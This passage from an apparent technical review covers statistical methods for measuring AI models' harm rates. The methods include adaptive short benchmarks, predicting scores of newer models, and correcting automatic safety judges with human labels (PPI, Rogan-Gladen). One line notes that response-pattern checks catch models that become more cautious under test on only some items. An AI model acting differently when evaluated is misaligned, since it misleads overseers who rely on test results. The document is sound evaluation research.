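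The ranking of models by truthfulness was the hardest to recover, and noisy scoring may be one reason. When the team collected answers from the same models again, the verdict changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. These changes largely average out over TruthfulQA's 817 items, but much less over a few.

Adaptive testing did best on single benchmarks. With about ten items, it estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and recovered the models' order with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items, the reduction in error shrank to 4% to 21%. By 50 items, random sampling matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for a combined score over all eight benchmarks (with OR-Bench-Hard scores reversed). Random sampling needed about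 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones on that score.

The two studies disagree about HarmBench, where only Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a benefit from adaptive testing. They had about twice as many calibration models, measured errors in the score as well as in the order, and used a different set of 296 items after filtering. Any of these could explain the difference, and testers shouldn't count on the benefit for a short HarmBench test.

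Improbable response patterns, the warning sign mentioned earlier, mainly catch models that become more cautious under test on only some of the items.

### What an error of 4.7 points can separate

An error of 4.7 points is small enough to rank three models with harm rates of 5%, 25% and 60%. When a tester compares two models, the combined error is about 6.6 points if the errors are independent, so a difference must exceed about 13 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. A test with this error can't detect the threefold difference between harm rates of 1% and 3%.

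The 4.7-point error is an average over many kinds of model, and it is probably smaller for very safe ones, whose scores vary less. Even so, 25 answers provide little information about small differences between safe models. On 25 random items, a model with a 1% harm rate has a 78% chance of giving no harmful answers, and a model with a 3% harm rate has a 47% chance. Telling the two apart with the usual 80% power takes about 770 random items per model.

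Well-chosen items could do much better if the new model fails where earlier models failed. In a bank of 1,000 items, a model with a 1% harm rate answers 10 items harmfully and a model with a 3% rate answers 30. Suppose these failures fall on the items that were hardest for earlier models. A test of the 25 hardest items would then catch 10 failures by the first model and 25 by the second, a clear difference. But if a change in training has moved the failures to other items, both models might pass all 25. The short test can't show whether the failures have moved, because it contains none of the other items.

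### When calibration pays for itself

Running 192 models on 5,255 items produces about a million answers. Generating and judging that many chat answers would cost about $90 at the low prices quoted in the first section. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, the answers alone would cost about $17,000.

Whether the calibration is worthwhile depends on what the tester would otherwise do. The three 25-item tests use 75 items in total, which saves 5,180 answers per model compared with running the whole suite. At that rate, the answers saved match those used for calibration after about 195 new models.

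A tester can instead take a plain random sample, which needs no calibration. A sample of *n* items has a standard error of at most √(0.25/*n*), so matching the errors of the three short tests takes at most 113, 149 and 59 items, or 321 in total. Compared with 321 items, the short tests save 246 answers per model, so they must be used on about 4,100 models to make up for a million calibration answers.

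Calibrating a short test on cheap models can save money when the models to be tested are expensive. If the calibration costs $90 and each answer from a new model costs 1.7 cents, skipping 246 answers saves about $4 per model, so the calibration pays for itself after about 22 models. But cheap models tend to be small or old, and may fail on different items from the model under test.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* took the results for four of its six item banks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, which saved much of the cost of calibration. For the other two, SafetyBench and WMDP, the researchers ran 29 models themselves, collecting some 370,000 multiple-choice answers in a day for about $100. They recommend IRT for expensive tests that many models will take, and the full bank for a one-off evaluation. Their experiments covered only single prompts in English.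 Long agent tasks remain untested. Skipping items would save the most money there, but calibrating a bank would also be expensive because each item costs so much to run.

### Why random splits are an easy test

Both safety studies used held-out models drawn at random from the same pool as the calibration models. Their results show that a short test works for another model of the same kind, but developers usually want to test a model newer than any in the pool.

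In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, the held-out models can closely resemble the calibration models. The study includes 36 models from Alibaba's Qwen family, as well as both GPT-4o mini and a dated version of it. When a random split holds out one of the two GPT-4o mini entries, the other is in the calibration set about three times in four. Random splits can also use newer models to help predict the scores of older ones, which no developer can do before a release. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the same items will remain informative for future models.

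*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 benchmark prediction methods on 19 accuracy benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method could use all the calibration models' answers but only 50 answers from each new model.

They began with random splits, as the safety studies did. Averaging 50 random items gave an error of 4.8 points. The most striking competitor was a simple regression, which works as follows:

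1. The tester picks 50 items at random.
2. For each calibration model, they collect its results on the 50 items and its score on the full benchmark.
3. They fit a linear formula that predicts the full score from the 50 results, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.
4. They apply the formula to the new model's 50 results.

This cut the error by 37% on average, compared with 30% for the combined IRT method from *tinyBenchmarks*, which chooses its items carefully. Trying 10,000 random sets of 50 items and keeping the best raised the reduction only to 42%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how the sample relates to the full score rather than from choosing the items.

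Zhang and colleagues then calibrated on the worst-performing half of the models and predicted the scores of the best 30%. The table gives the average error in points.

| Method | Random split, 50 items | Better models, 50 items | Better models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
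| Combined IRT method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected prediction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The IRT method no longer did better than a plain average, and the regression did about three times worse than that average. Running four times as many items barely helped the regression. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such prediction "fails just when it is most needed".

A simplified example shows why regression fails so badly. Suppose the calibration models have an average score of 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 50-item scores have a random error of 7 points. Most of the variation in the 50-item scores is noise, so the best formula moves each score about two thirds of the way back towards 60%. This cuts the typical error from 7 points to about 4 for a model similar to the calibration models, but a new model whose true score is 85% gets an estimate of about 68%.

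In safety testing, underestimating harm would be more dangerous than overestimating it. If a fault in training makes a new model far more harmful than its predecessors, the formula pulls the estimate down towards their harm rates, as a strong prior would.

With random splits, regression on 50 items had an error of 2.9 points, while averaging 100 random items had an error of 3.3. This does not fit another claim by Zhang and colleagues, that averaging twice as many random items beats every method even with random splits. The claim does hold for better models, where averaging 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points and the best result from 50 items was 4.0.

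Calibrating on the bottom half and testing on the top 30% is also a harsher test than most releases would be. *Zipbench* (2026) used a milder split, building short tests from the weakest 75% of models and trying them on the strongest 25%. tinyBenchmarks was off by 3.9 points, hardly more than the 3.7 points when it was calibrated on the middle 75% and tested on both extremes. A linear version of SparseEval was off by 28 points. The comparison doesn't include the plain average on randomly chosen items, so it can't show whether tinyBenchmarks was still worth using, but the results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that IRT predictions remain much more accurate than some learned formulas on stronger models.

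For safety benchmarks, the obvious experiment would be to calibrate on older models and predict the scores of newer ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their response data, so this wouldn't require running any models again. The predictions could turn out to be accurate or not. They also come from a regression on the calibration models, but it has only two inputs, which may make it less fragile than a formula with 50.

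### Predicting from scattered results

Two other projects from 2026 evaluated their methods with harder tests than a random split. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tried to avoid running whole benchmarks. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, 23% of the possible pairs, and built a program called BenchPress to fill in the rest. It predicts a score from the benchmark's average, the model's general level, and a correction based on two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error on the hidden ones was 4.6 points.

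They also took 27 models and predicted each one's scores using only models released before it and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error because they count each known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 30 published scores, ten of them known, a third of the errors counted are zero. The reported median is then the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 scores that were actually predicted, so three quarters of those errors are larger.

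BenchPress is more accurate when its data include recent models and at least one model with a similar profile, which fits the findings of Zhang and colleagues. Zeng and Papailiopoulos can also estimate which predictions are reliable. The 20% rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points, and a tester could run the benchmarks for the rest.

Safety scores are likely to be harder to predict than most other benchmark scores, because the strongest pattern in the data is general capability, and a benchmark listed only as "Safety" is among the five most weakly related to it. A model's mathematics and coding results may be of little use for predicting what it refuses.

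*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where models have answered different questions. Its method, PKPS, turns each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It treats two models as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions, and predicts a new model's score from the five most similar models. When predicting a model's score, the researchers left out every other model from the same developer. This removed the closely related models that make prediction easier under random splits.

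On 18 tasks in mathematics, translation, medicine and law, with one answer per task from the new model, PKPS had an average error of 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the raw score. With eight answers per task, the raw score had the smaller error, 9.2 points against 10.9 for PKPS. A weighted average of the two had an error of 7.3 points. The method is most useful when a tester has almost no answers, but its errors are then far too large for measuring a low harm rate. Helm and colleagues did not try it on safety tasks, and leaving out one developer's models differs from predicting a new generation.

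### Correcting the predictions

The most convincing way to handle new models is to check the predictions against the new model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues run the new model on 50 random items and learn to predict its result on each item from earlier models' results on the same item. They then predict its results on the rest of the bank and adjust the estimate by the average prediction error on the 50 items. This corrected prediction was the only method in the table above that beat a plain average both for similar models and for better ones. The next section applies the same correction to automatic judges.

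If the earlier models predict the new model's results poorly, the correction removes most of the resulting error, and the estimate is about as precise as one from the random sample alone. The benefit depends on how closely the predictions follow the real results. When the bank is much larger than the sample, the correction can cut the standard error by about 29% at a correlation of 0.7 and about 13% at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured similar gains, with errors 30% smaller than a plain average for models similar to the earlier ones and 12.6% smaller for better models. For better models, the gain fell to 2.3% with 200 items. The gain was small but dependable, since at 50 items the method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

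Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, turned the idea into a method that also gives confidence intervals. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, and a program fills the gaps in the new model's row using patterns in the older rows. To measure the program's errors, they hide one group of the new model's real results at a time and predict them from everything else. The correction uses only the errors on these hidden results, so results the program was given can't make it look more accurate than it is.

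They tested the method on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, following instructions, translation, programming and answering questions from sources. When the new models had answered only a small share of the items, the intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than ordinary ones, a reduction that would otherwise require about 1.6 times as many answers. The advantage shrank as the models answered more items. The method needed about 45% of the items to match an ordinary sample of 60%. The nominal 90% intervals contained the true score about 90% of the time.

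Fisch and colleagues also varied which older models they used. When they used only the lowest-scoring ones, the intervals remained valid but the gain was smallest. This behavior suits tests of a new generation of models, because poor predictions reduce precision without producing a confident wrong answer. For comparing two new models, giving both the same items and then applying the correction worked best, so the method adds to the benefit of pairing.

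A tester can also compare a new model's answers with an older model's stored ones, but a hosted model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one hosted model whose results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from its results two months earlier, when ordinary variation would have changed about 2%.

For rare harms, the method has the same weakness as the ordinary normal interval. Fisch and colleagues weight the predictions by how closely they track the new model's real results. If every sampled answer is safe, those results don't vary with the predictions, so the predictions get zero weight and the interval again runs from 0% to 0%.

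## Correcting an automatic judge with a few human labels

An automatic judge can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but its mistakes affect its count of harmful answers. The correction at the end of the last section also works here, with the judge's verdicts as the predictions and human labels as the true results. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI).

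### Why the raw count is wrong

Let *p* be the true harm rate, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (its sensitivity), and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

of all answers, and its bias is

*q* − *p* = *f*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *s*)*p*

The error in a judge's measured harm rate is the share of answers it wrongly flags minus the share it wrongly passes. These shares cancel only by chance. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, they cancel at a true harm rate of 16.7%. At a true rate of 1%, the judge flags 2.88% of answers, nearly three times too many. Having the judge mark more answers makes the result more misleading in one respect, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong rate. With 50,000 answers, the usual 95% interval would run from about 2.7% to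 3.0%.

The bias also distorts comparisons. A second model with a harm rate of 0.5% would have 2.44% of its answers flagged, so a twofold difference in harm rates would look like a difference of less than a fifth. The judge would still rank the two models correctly if it had the same error rates on both. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that high agreement with people doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If a judge and a person agree on a share *r* of answers, the bias can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction, and it can differ from model to model. With 97.9% agreement, the judge can reliably rank two models only if their true rates are more than 4.2 percentage points apart.

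Researchers often report that an automatic judge agrees closely with people, then run their statistics on its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used an automatic judge alone to estimate how much better one machine translation system was than another. The resulting nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

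### The PPI estimator

Suppose a judge marks *N* answers, and people and the judge both mark another *n*. All of them must be random draws from the same population of answers. Write *y* for a human label and *j* for a verdict, each 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The PPI estimate is

*p̂* = (average of *j* over the *N* answers) + (average of *y* − *j* over the *n* answers)

The first average is precise but biased, and the second estimates the bias and removes it. The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. Its variance is

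Var(*j*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *j*)/*n*

When the judge has given many verdicts, the first term is close to zero. The second term depends on how often the judge and the human labelers disagree, and only more human labels can reduce it.

A poor judge can make the second term larger than Var(*y*)/*n*, the variance from using the human labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore gives the verdicts a weight λ:

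*p̂* = (average of *y* over the *n*) + λ × (average of *j* over the *N* − average of *j* over the *n*)

If the judge flagged unusually many of the *n* answers, people probably saw an unusually harmful sample, and the formula lowers the estimate accordingly. With λ = 0 the tester ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 this is plain PPI. The best weight is

λ = Cov(*y*, *j*) / ( (1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*j*) )

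For yes-or-no verdicts and a large *N*, this equals the chance that a flagged answer is harmful minus the chance that an unflagged one is. At the best weight, the variance is

( Var(*y*)/*n* ) × ( 1 − ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*) )

where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdict and the human label. (The earlier section on related items used the same letter for the correlation within clusters.) As *N* grows, the variance falls towards 1 − ρ² times what the human labels alone would give. The judge can therefore multiply the effective number of labels by at most

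1 / (1 − ρ²)

The judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a share ρ². In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) gives an example where ρ² = 0.7 and the target is the precision that 200 human labels would give without a judge. With 2,000 judge verdicts, 65 human labels are enough, but adding more verdicts can't reduce that number below 60.

### One judge, worked through

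If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, the judge described above agrees with people on 97.9% of all answers (0.9% that both call harmful and 97.02% that both call safe). A judge that never flagged anything would agree with people on 99% of answers, even though it would miss every harmful one.

The two variances and the covariance are

- Var(*y*) = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099
- Var(*j*) = 0.0288 × 0.9712 = 0.0280
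- Cov(*y*, *j*) = 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.0288) = 0.0087

so ρ² = 0.0087² / (0.0099 × 0.0280), or about 0.27. The judge can save about 27% of the labels, which means that 730 labels do the work of 1,000.

Now suppose the judge marks 50,000 answers and flags 1,440 of them. People label another 1,000 and find 10 harmful. The judge flags 9 of those 10, along with 20 safe answers. Plain PPI gives 2.88% + (1.0% − 2.9%) = 0.98%. With the best weight, about 0.31, the estimate is 1.0% + 0.31 × (2.88% − 2.9%), or 0.99%. The two estimates are almost the same because this labelled sample is typical. With an untypical sample, the methods would differ in how far their estimates fell from the true rate.

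| Method | Standard error | Human labels that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.31 points | 1,000 |
| Plain PPI | 0.46 points | 470 |
| PPI with the best weight | 0.27 points | 1,370 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction (explained below) | 0.52 points | 370 |

Plain PPI does worse than human labels alone because only 31% of the judge's flags are correct. It does better only when that share is above about half.

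For rare harms, ρ² is close to the judge's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its flags that are right, which here gives 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28. Reducing wrong flags would improve this judge more than catching more harmful answers. Catching every harmful answer would raise ρ² only to 0.33, while cutting wrong flags from 2% of safe answers to 0.2% would raise it to 0.74, with sensitivity still at 0.9.

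The same judge becomes less useful as the model becomes safer:

| True harm rate | Judge's raw count | Agreement with people | ρ² | Effective labels multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 94.0% | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10.8% | 97.2% | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 97.9% | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 98.0% | 0.04 | 1.04 |

Agreement rises down the table, while the saving falls almost to zero. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. By that rule, this judge is worth using to test a model that answers one prompt in ten harmfully, but too poor to use on a model that answers one in a thousand harmfully.

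### A theorem that limits the saving to half

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any method of this kind could save when the model under test is better than the judge. Their result rests on these premises:

1. Each answer has a true score of 0 or 1, and the judge's verdict is also 0 or 1.
2. The tester draws the answers at random, without choosing which ones people label.
3. The estimate must be correct on average, and the tester uses only the labels and verdicts, with no model of how they depend on the prompt.
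4. The judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time.
5. The judge's agreement rate is no higher than the model's own score.

Under the first three premises, no method has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight, so no method can multiply the effective number of labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). The last two premises imply that ρ² is at most 0.5, so a judge can at most double the effective number of labels, however many answers it marks.

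In safety terms, the model's score is its share of safe answers, so the fifth premise says that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model gives harmful answers. Some of those mistakes are missed harms and the rest are wrong flags. If the mistakes equal or outnumber the harmful answers, the wrong flags must equal or outnumber the harmful answers that the judge catches. At most half the flags are then right, and since ρ² for a rare harm is roughly that share times the sensitivity, it can't be much above a half. (The exact limit takes more algebra.)

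Dorner and colleagues then calculated the largest possible gain on real data. On MMLU, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The gain was below two, often far below, in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers, the gain from using GPT-4 as the judge was close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model they used judged the weakest.

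Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. With probabilities, using Llama 3.1 405B as the judge slightly more than doubled the effective number of labels for testing Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge. The gain was not more than double for models as accurate as the judge or more accurate.

### Does the premise fit safety tests?

The justification for the fifth premise applies poorly to safety testing. Dorner and colleagues have in mind tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as giving it, so that a model better than the judge will also be right where the judge is wrong. But a safe model may reach its 99% by refusing, which takes no special skill, and plain refusals are so easy to recognise that a judge much weaker than the model could identify them almost perfectly.

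If a model is safe 99% of the time, the theorem's premise holds for any judge that is wrong on at least 1% of answers, whatever the reason for its mistakes. The limit applies to the example judge whenever the model's harm rate is below about 2.2%. At a harm rate of 10%, the limit no longer applies, and the same judge can more than triple the effective number of human labels. The theorem therefore covers the safest models, for which developers most need precise harm rates, but not the weak or jailbroken models on which researchers often test their judges.

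A more general form of the theorem covers judges that are more accurate than the model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε no greater than 1, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 2/ε. For a tenfold increase at a harm rate of 1%, the judge would have to be wrong on no more than 0.2% of answers.

Published checks suggest that few judges are that good. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 200 answers, half of which the main judge, GPT-4o-mini, had marked unsafe. Agreement ranged from 82% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 93% for GPT-4o-mini. Because the sample was balanced, these figures are a poor guide to agreement on a model that nearly always refuses. People found 13 unsafe answers among the 100 that GPT-4o-mini marked safe, but only one safe answer among the 100 it marked unsafe.

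The paper concludes that its harm rates are mild underestimates, but the size of the error depends on the model. If the judge flagged 5% of a model's answers and 13% of the rest were also unsafe, the true rate would be about 17%. That 13% would probably be lower for a model that refuses plainly, but confirming this requires labels. In this example, the judge is right more often than the model is safe (88% against 83%), so the theorem's limit doesn't apply. This doesn't guarantee a large saving, since ρ² is still only about 0.25.

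Dorner and colleagues name several exceptions to this limit. Larger gains are possible when judging is much easier than the task, when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or when the model under test is weaker than the judge. Judging is much easier when it only means detecting plain refusals, but probably not when it means deciding whether a chemistry answer would really help a poisoner. A tester can also depart from uniform random sampling, for instance by choosing which answers people label, which the next section covers. But the limit also applies to cheap human raters. If crowdworkers disagree with experts as often as the model fails, their labels save no more expert labels than a language model's verdicts would.

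### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978, solves the equation for the raw count:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The tester estimates *s* and *f* from the human labels and puts them into the formula. For the example judge, (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 gives the correct harm rate of 1%. But if the tester estimates *f* at 3% instead of 2%, the result is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction for a judge that wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs of review comments, a rate of 3.2%. Whenever the judge's raw rate fell below 3.2%, the corrected estimate was zero. In a safety test with 94 safe labelled answers, the example judge would wrongly flag three or more about 29% of the time, and the corrected harm rate would then be zero.

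*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a judge for customer-transaction agents reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. The Rogan-Gladen formula cannot recover the defect rate from a count of zero. PPI works better here because its estimate depends only on the human labels when the judge flags nothing. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that even plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

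Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over PPI in that a tester can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model, while PPI requires people to label some of each new model's answers. Reuse is safe only if the judge errs at the same rates on every model, and Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it often doesn't. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an *s* − *f* of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In Fiedler's case study, comparing models using shared error rates gave a confident but wrong result about which was better.

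A similar error could easily arise between two releases. Suppose a new model is still harmful 1% of the time but gives more detail in its safe answers, so the judge wrongly flags 3% of them instead of 2%. A developer who corrected the results with the old error rates would estimate a harm rate of 2.1% and think that harm had doubled.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, return to modelling the judge's errors. They search for the harm rate, sensitivity and false-flag rate that together best explain all the labels and verdicts, but allow the last two to vary only within a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels. This limit reduces variance but adds some bias, so the third premise of the theorem no longer holds. The gains are modest. The mean squared error fell by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped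 the answers by the judge's confidence. A 30% reduction has about the same effect as using 1.4 times as many labels.

The bounds are unreliable when harms are rare. If the labelled sample contains no harmful answers, the data provide no information about sensitivity, and the central 75% of a flat prior runs from 12.5% to 87.5%. That range excludes the example judge's true sensitivity of 90%.

### Stratified PPI and multiple judges

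Most later work tries to raise ρ² or make better use of it. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score and corrected each group separately. This helps when the judge is too strict in one group and too lenient in another, or much noisier in some groups than in others. On a set of 2,727 machine-written summaries, they report that 300 human ratings combined with the judge gave about the same precision as 600 without it. They also report intervals up to about 20% narrower than with human ratings alone, compared with 10% for ordinary PPI. Without a judge, narrowing the intervals by 20% would take only about 1.6 times as many ratings, so the doubling is the more optimistic figure.

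Stratifying doesn't get far past the twofold limit. When Dorner and colleagues treated the 57 subjects in MMLU as groups, GPT-4 never more than doubled the effective number of labels in any subject for the two stronger models it judged. When those two models judged GPT-4, one more than doubled it in six subjects and the other in one.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI to several judges with different prices. For example, people label a few answers, an expensive judge marks those and more, and a cheap judge marks very many. The expensive judge's scores are used to correct the cheap judge's, and are themselves corrected using the human labels. The method uses the price of each judge and the correlations between all the scores to calculate how many answers each should mark. The tester first needs a labelled sample to estimate those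 correlations. With a small budget, the method used mostly cheap judges, and it added better ones as the budget grew. In three sets of experiments, it had a lower error than existing methods at the same cost.

A second judge adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two judges each have the example judge's error rates, their errors are independent, and an answer counts as flagged only if both flag it. At a harm rate of 1%, ρ² would rise from 0.27 to 0.77. Real judges, however, can miss the same harmful answers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) examined ten answers that people had labelled harmful and a judge had confidently missed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. The stronger models were more useful on borderline answers, where GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones,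 compared with 58% for GPT-4o-mini. Better judges may therefore raise ρ² by wrongly flagging fewer harmless answers, but testers can't rely on them to find every kind of harm.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. Its method, LACE, estimates a model's accuracy separately for each topic or difficulty level by combining judge scores with other automatic signals, such as the model's stated confidence and the disagreement between judges. On eight benchmarks it was 2.7 to 11 times as efficient. By the paper's own formula, an elevenfold gain needs signals that explain at least 91% of the variation in correctness within a topic or difficulty level, though part of the gain may come from sharing results between neighbouring difficulty levels. The benchmarks consisted of mathematics, science and other questions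 with known answers. A judge that can solve the problem itself can reach such figures, but nobody has shown them for harmful requests.

### Choosing a judge by the labels it saves

Testers who use a judge to save labels should choose it by ρ² rather than by its agreement with people. Gao and colleagues ranked automatic translation metrics this way. For each pair of translation systems, they calculated the squared correlation between the human score differences and the metric's score differences, then averaged the results over all pairs. An average of 0.4 means that the metric saves about 40% of human ratings in comparisons between systems. Because of the squaring, even a metric that is consistently wrong scores well, which is appropriate because PPI can use it with a negative weight.

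The new measure distinguished between metrics more often than the usual ones did. On a Japanese-English dataset with 35 metrics, it showed significant differences in 500 of the 595 pairs, compared with 389 for the ordinary correlation between average scores. Gao and colleagues also confirmed the benefit of pairing. When the two systems translated different texts, the variance of the corrected difference was 11% to 167% higher, depending on the dataset.

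The original tests of the measure covered only translation. A safety tester who uses it should calculate it at the harm rate of the model under test, because ρ² for the same judge can fall from 0.72 to 0.04 as the model gets safer.

### When there are too few labels

The formulas for PPI assume a large labelled sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that they differ noticeably from simulations when there are fewer than 20 labels, and Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15. Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test could give too many false positives in small samples. One reason is that the tester has to estimate the weight λ from the same few labels, so Arawjo shrinks the estimate when there are too few labels to estimate it reliably.

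Minimum numbers like these are far too low for rare harms. If 1% of answers are harmful, a sample of 20 labelled answers has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones. The tuned estimate is then zero with no margin of error, as with the corrected predictions in the last section.

Plain PPI can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving an interval that is too narrow. In about 12% of samples of 100 labels, people and the example judge will agree on every answer. The estimated correction is then zero, with zero variance, and the tester reports the judge's raw 2.88%, give or take 0.15 points. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which combines predictions with a choice of which cases to label, reports that its intervals contained the true value far too rarely on a dataset of rare events. Before trusting a corrected interval, a tester should check that the labelled sample contains a reasonable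 number of both harmful answers and judge errors.

Larger samples can still leave a wide margin of error. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a Rogan-Gladen correction reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2. After allowing for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points.

### The prompts still have to be right

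PPI corrects the judge towards the human labels, so it can't correct errors in those labels. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, two annotators used the same written categories and still disagreed on 29 of 200 answers. The final labels followed one designated annotator in those cases, and the corrected rate could have been different if they had followed the other.

PPI also cannot make up for a shortage of prompts. If a team has 50 expert-written prompts and one answer to each, people can label all 50 answers. A perfect judge would give the same precision as those 50 labels. PPI saves a lot of labeling only when there are many more answers than people can label.

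Above all, the prompts must come from the population the tester wants to describe. PPI with an excellent judge would measure model A's 30% harm rate on hard prompts, from the first section, more precisely, but it wouldn't bring the tester closer to the rate in real use. If the test and real use differ only in how common each topic is, the tester can reweight the topics, and Zhang, Lyu and colleagues give a version of their estimator that does this. Reweighting assumes that the prompts within each topic resemble the ones users send, and it can't correct for topics the test left out.

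## Dividing a budget between judge and people

In the last section, the number of human labels was fixed. A tester with a fixed budget has to choose that number, as well as how many answers the judge should mark and which of them people should check. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) solve this problem for a simple set-up in which a cheap rater marks every answer, an expensive one marks some of them, and the tester wants the smallest error the budget allows.

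### How many answers to label

As before, *j* is the judge's verdict on an answer and *y* is the human label. Let *T* be the number of answers and π the probability that a person labels a given answer. The estimate is

*p̂* = (1/*T*) × Σ ( *j* + (*y* − *j*) × ξ/π )

where ξ is 1 if a person labelled the answer and 0 if nobody did. If people label one answer in 20, each correction counts 20 times, to stand in for the 19 answers that nobody checked. When π is the same for every answer, this is plain PPI.

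The variance of the estimate and the cost of the test are

variance = ( Var − MSE + MSE/π ) / *T*

cost = *T* × ( *c_h*π + *c_g* )

Here *c_h* is the price of a human label and *c_g* the price of a verdict. Var is the variance of the human labels, *p*(1 − *p*) for a harm rate *p*. MSE is the average of (*y* − *j*)², which for yes-or-no verdicts is the share of answers on which judge and people disagree. A low π lets the tester afford more answers but makes each correction noisier. For a fixed budget, the best balance is

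π = √( (*c_g*/*c_h*) × MSE/(Var − MSE) )

The formula applies when MSE is below Var × *c_h*/(*c_h* + *c_g*). If the judge errs more than that, people should label everything.

Suppose half of a jailbroken model's answers are harmful, so Var is 0.25. The judge disagrees with people on 5% of answers, and a verdict costs a hundredth as much as a human label. The best share of answers for people to label is then √(0.01 × 0.05/0.20), or 5%. A standard error of 2 percentage points would take 625 human labels without the judge. With the judge, it takes 3,000 answers, of which people label 150. The 3,000 verdicts cost as much as 30 labels, so the total cost equals that of 180 labels, about 29% of the cost without the judge. Labelling 2.5% or 10% of answers instead would raise the cost by only 7%.

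These savings do not account for the cost of the answers. If each new prompt cost as much as a human label, the 3,000-answer test would cost two and a half times as much as the 625-answer one.

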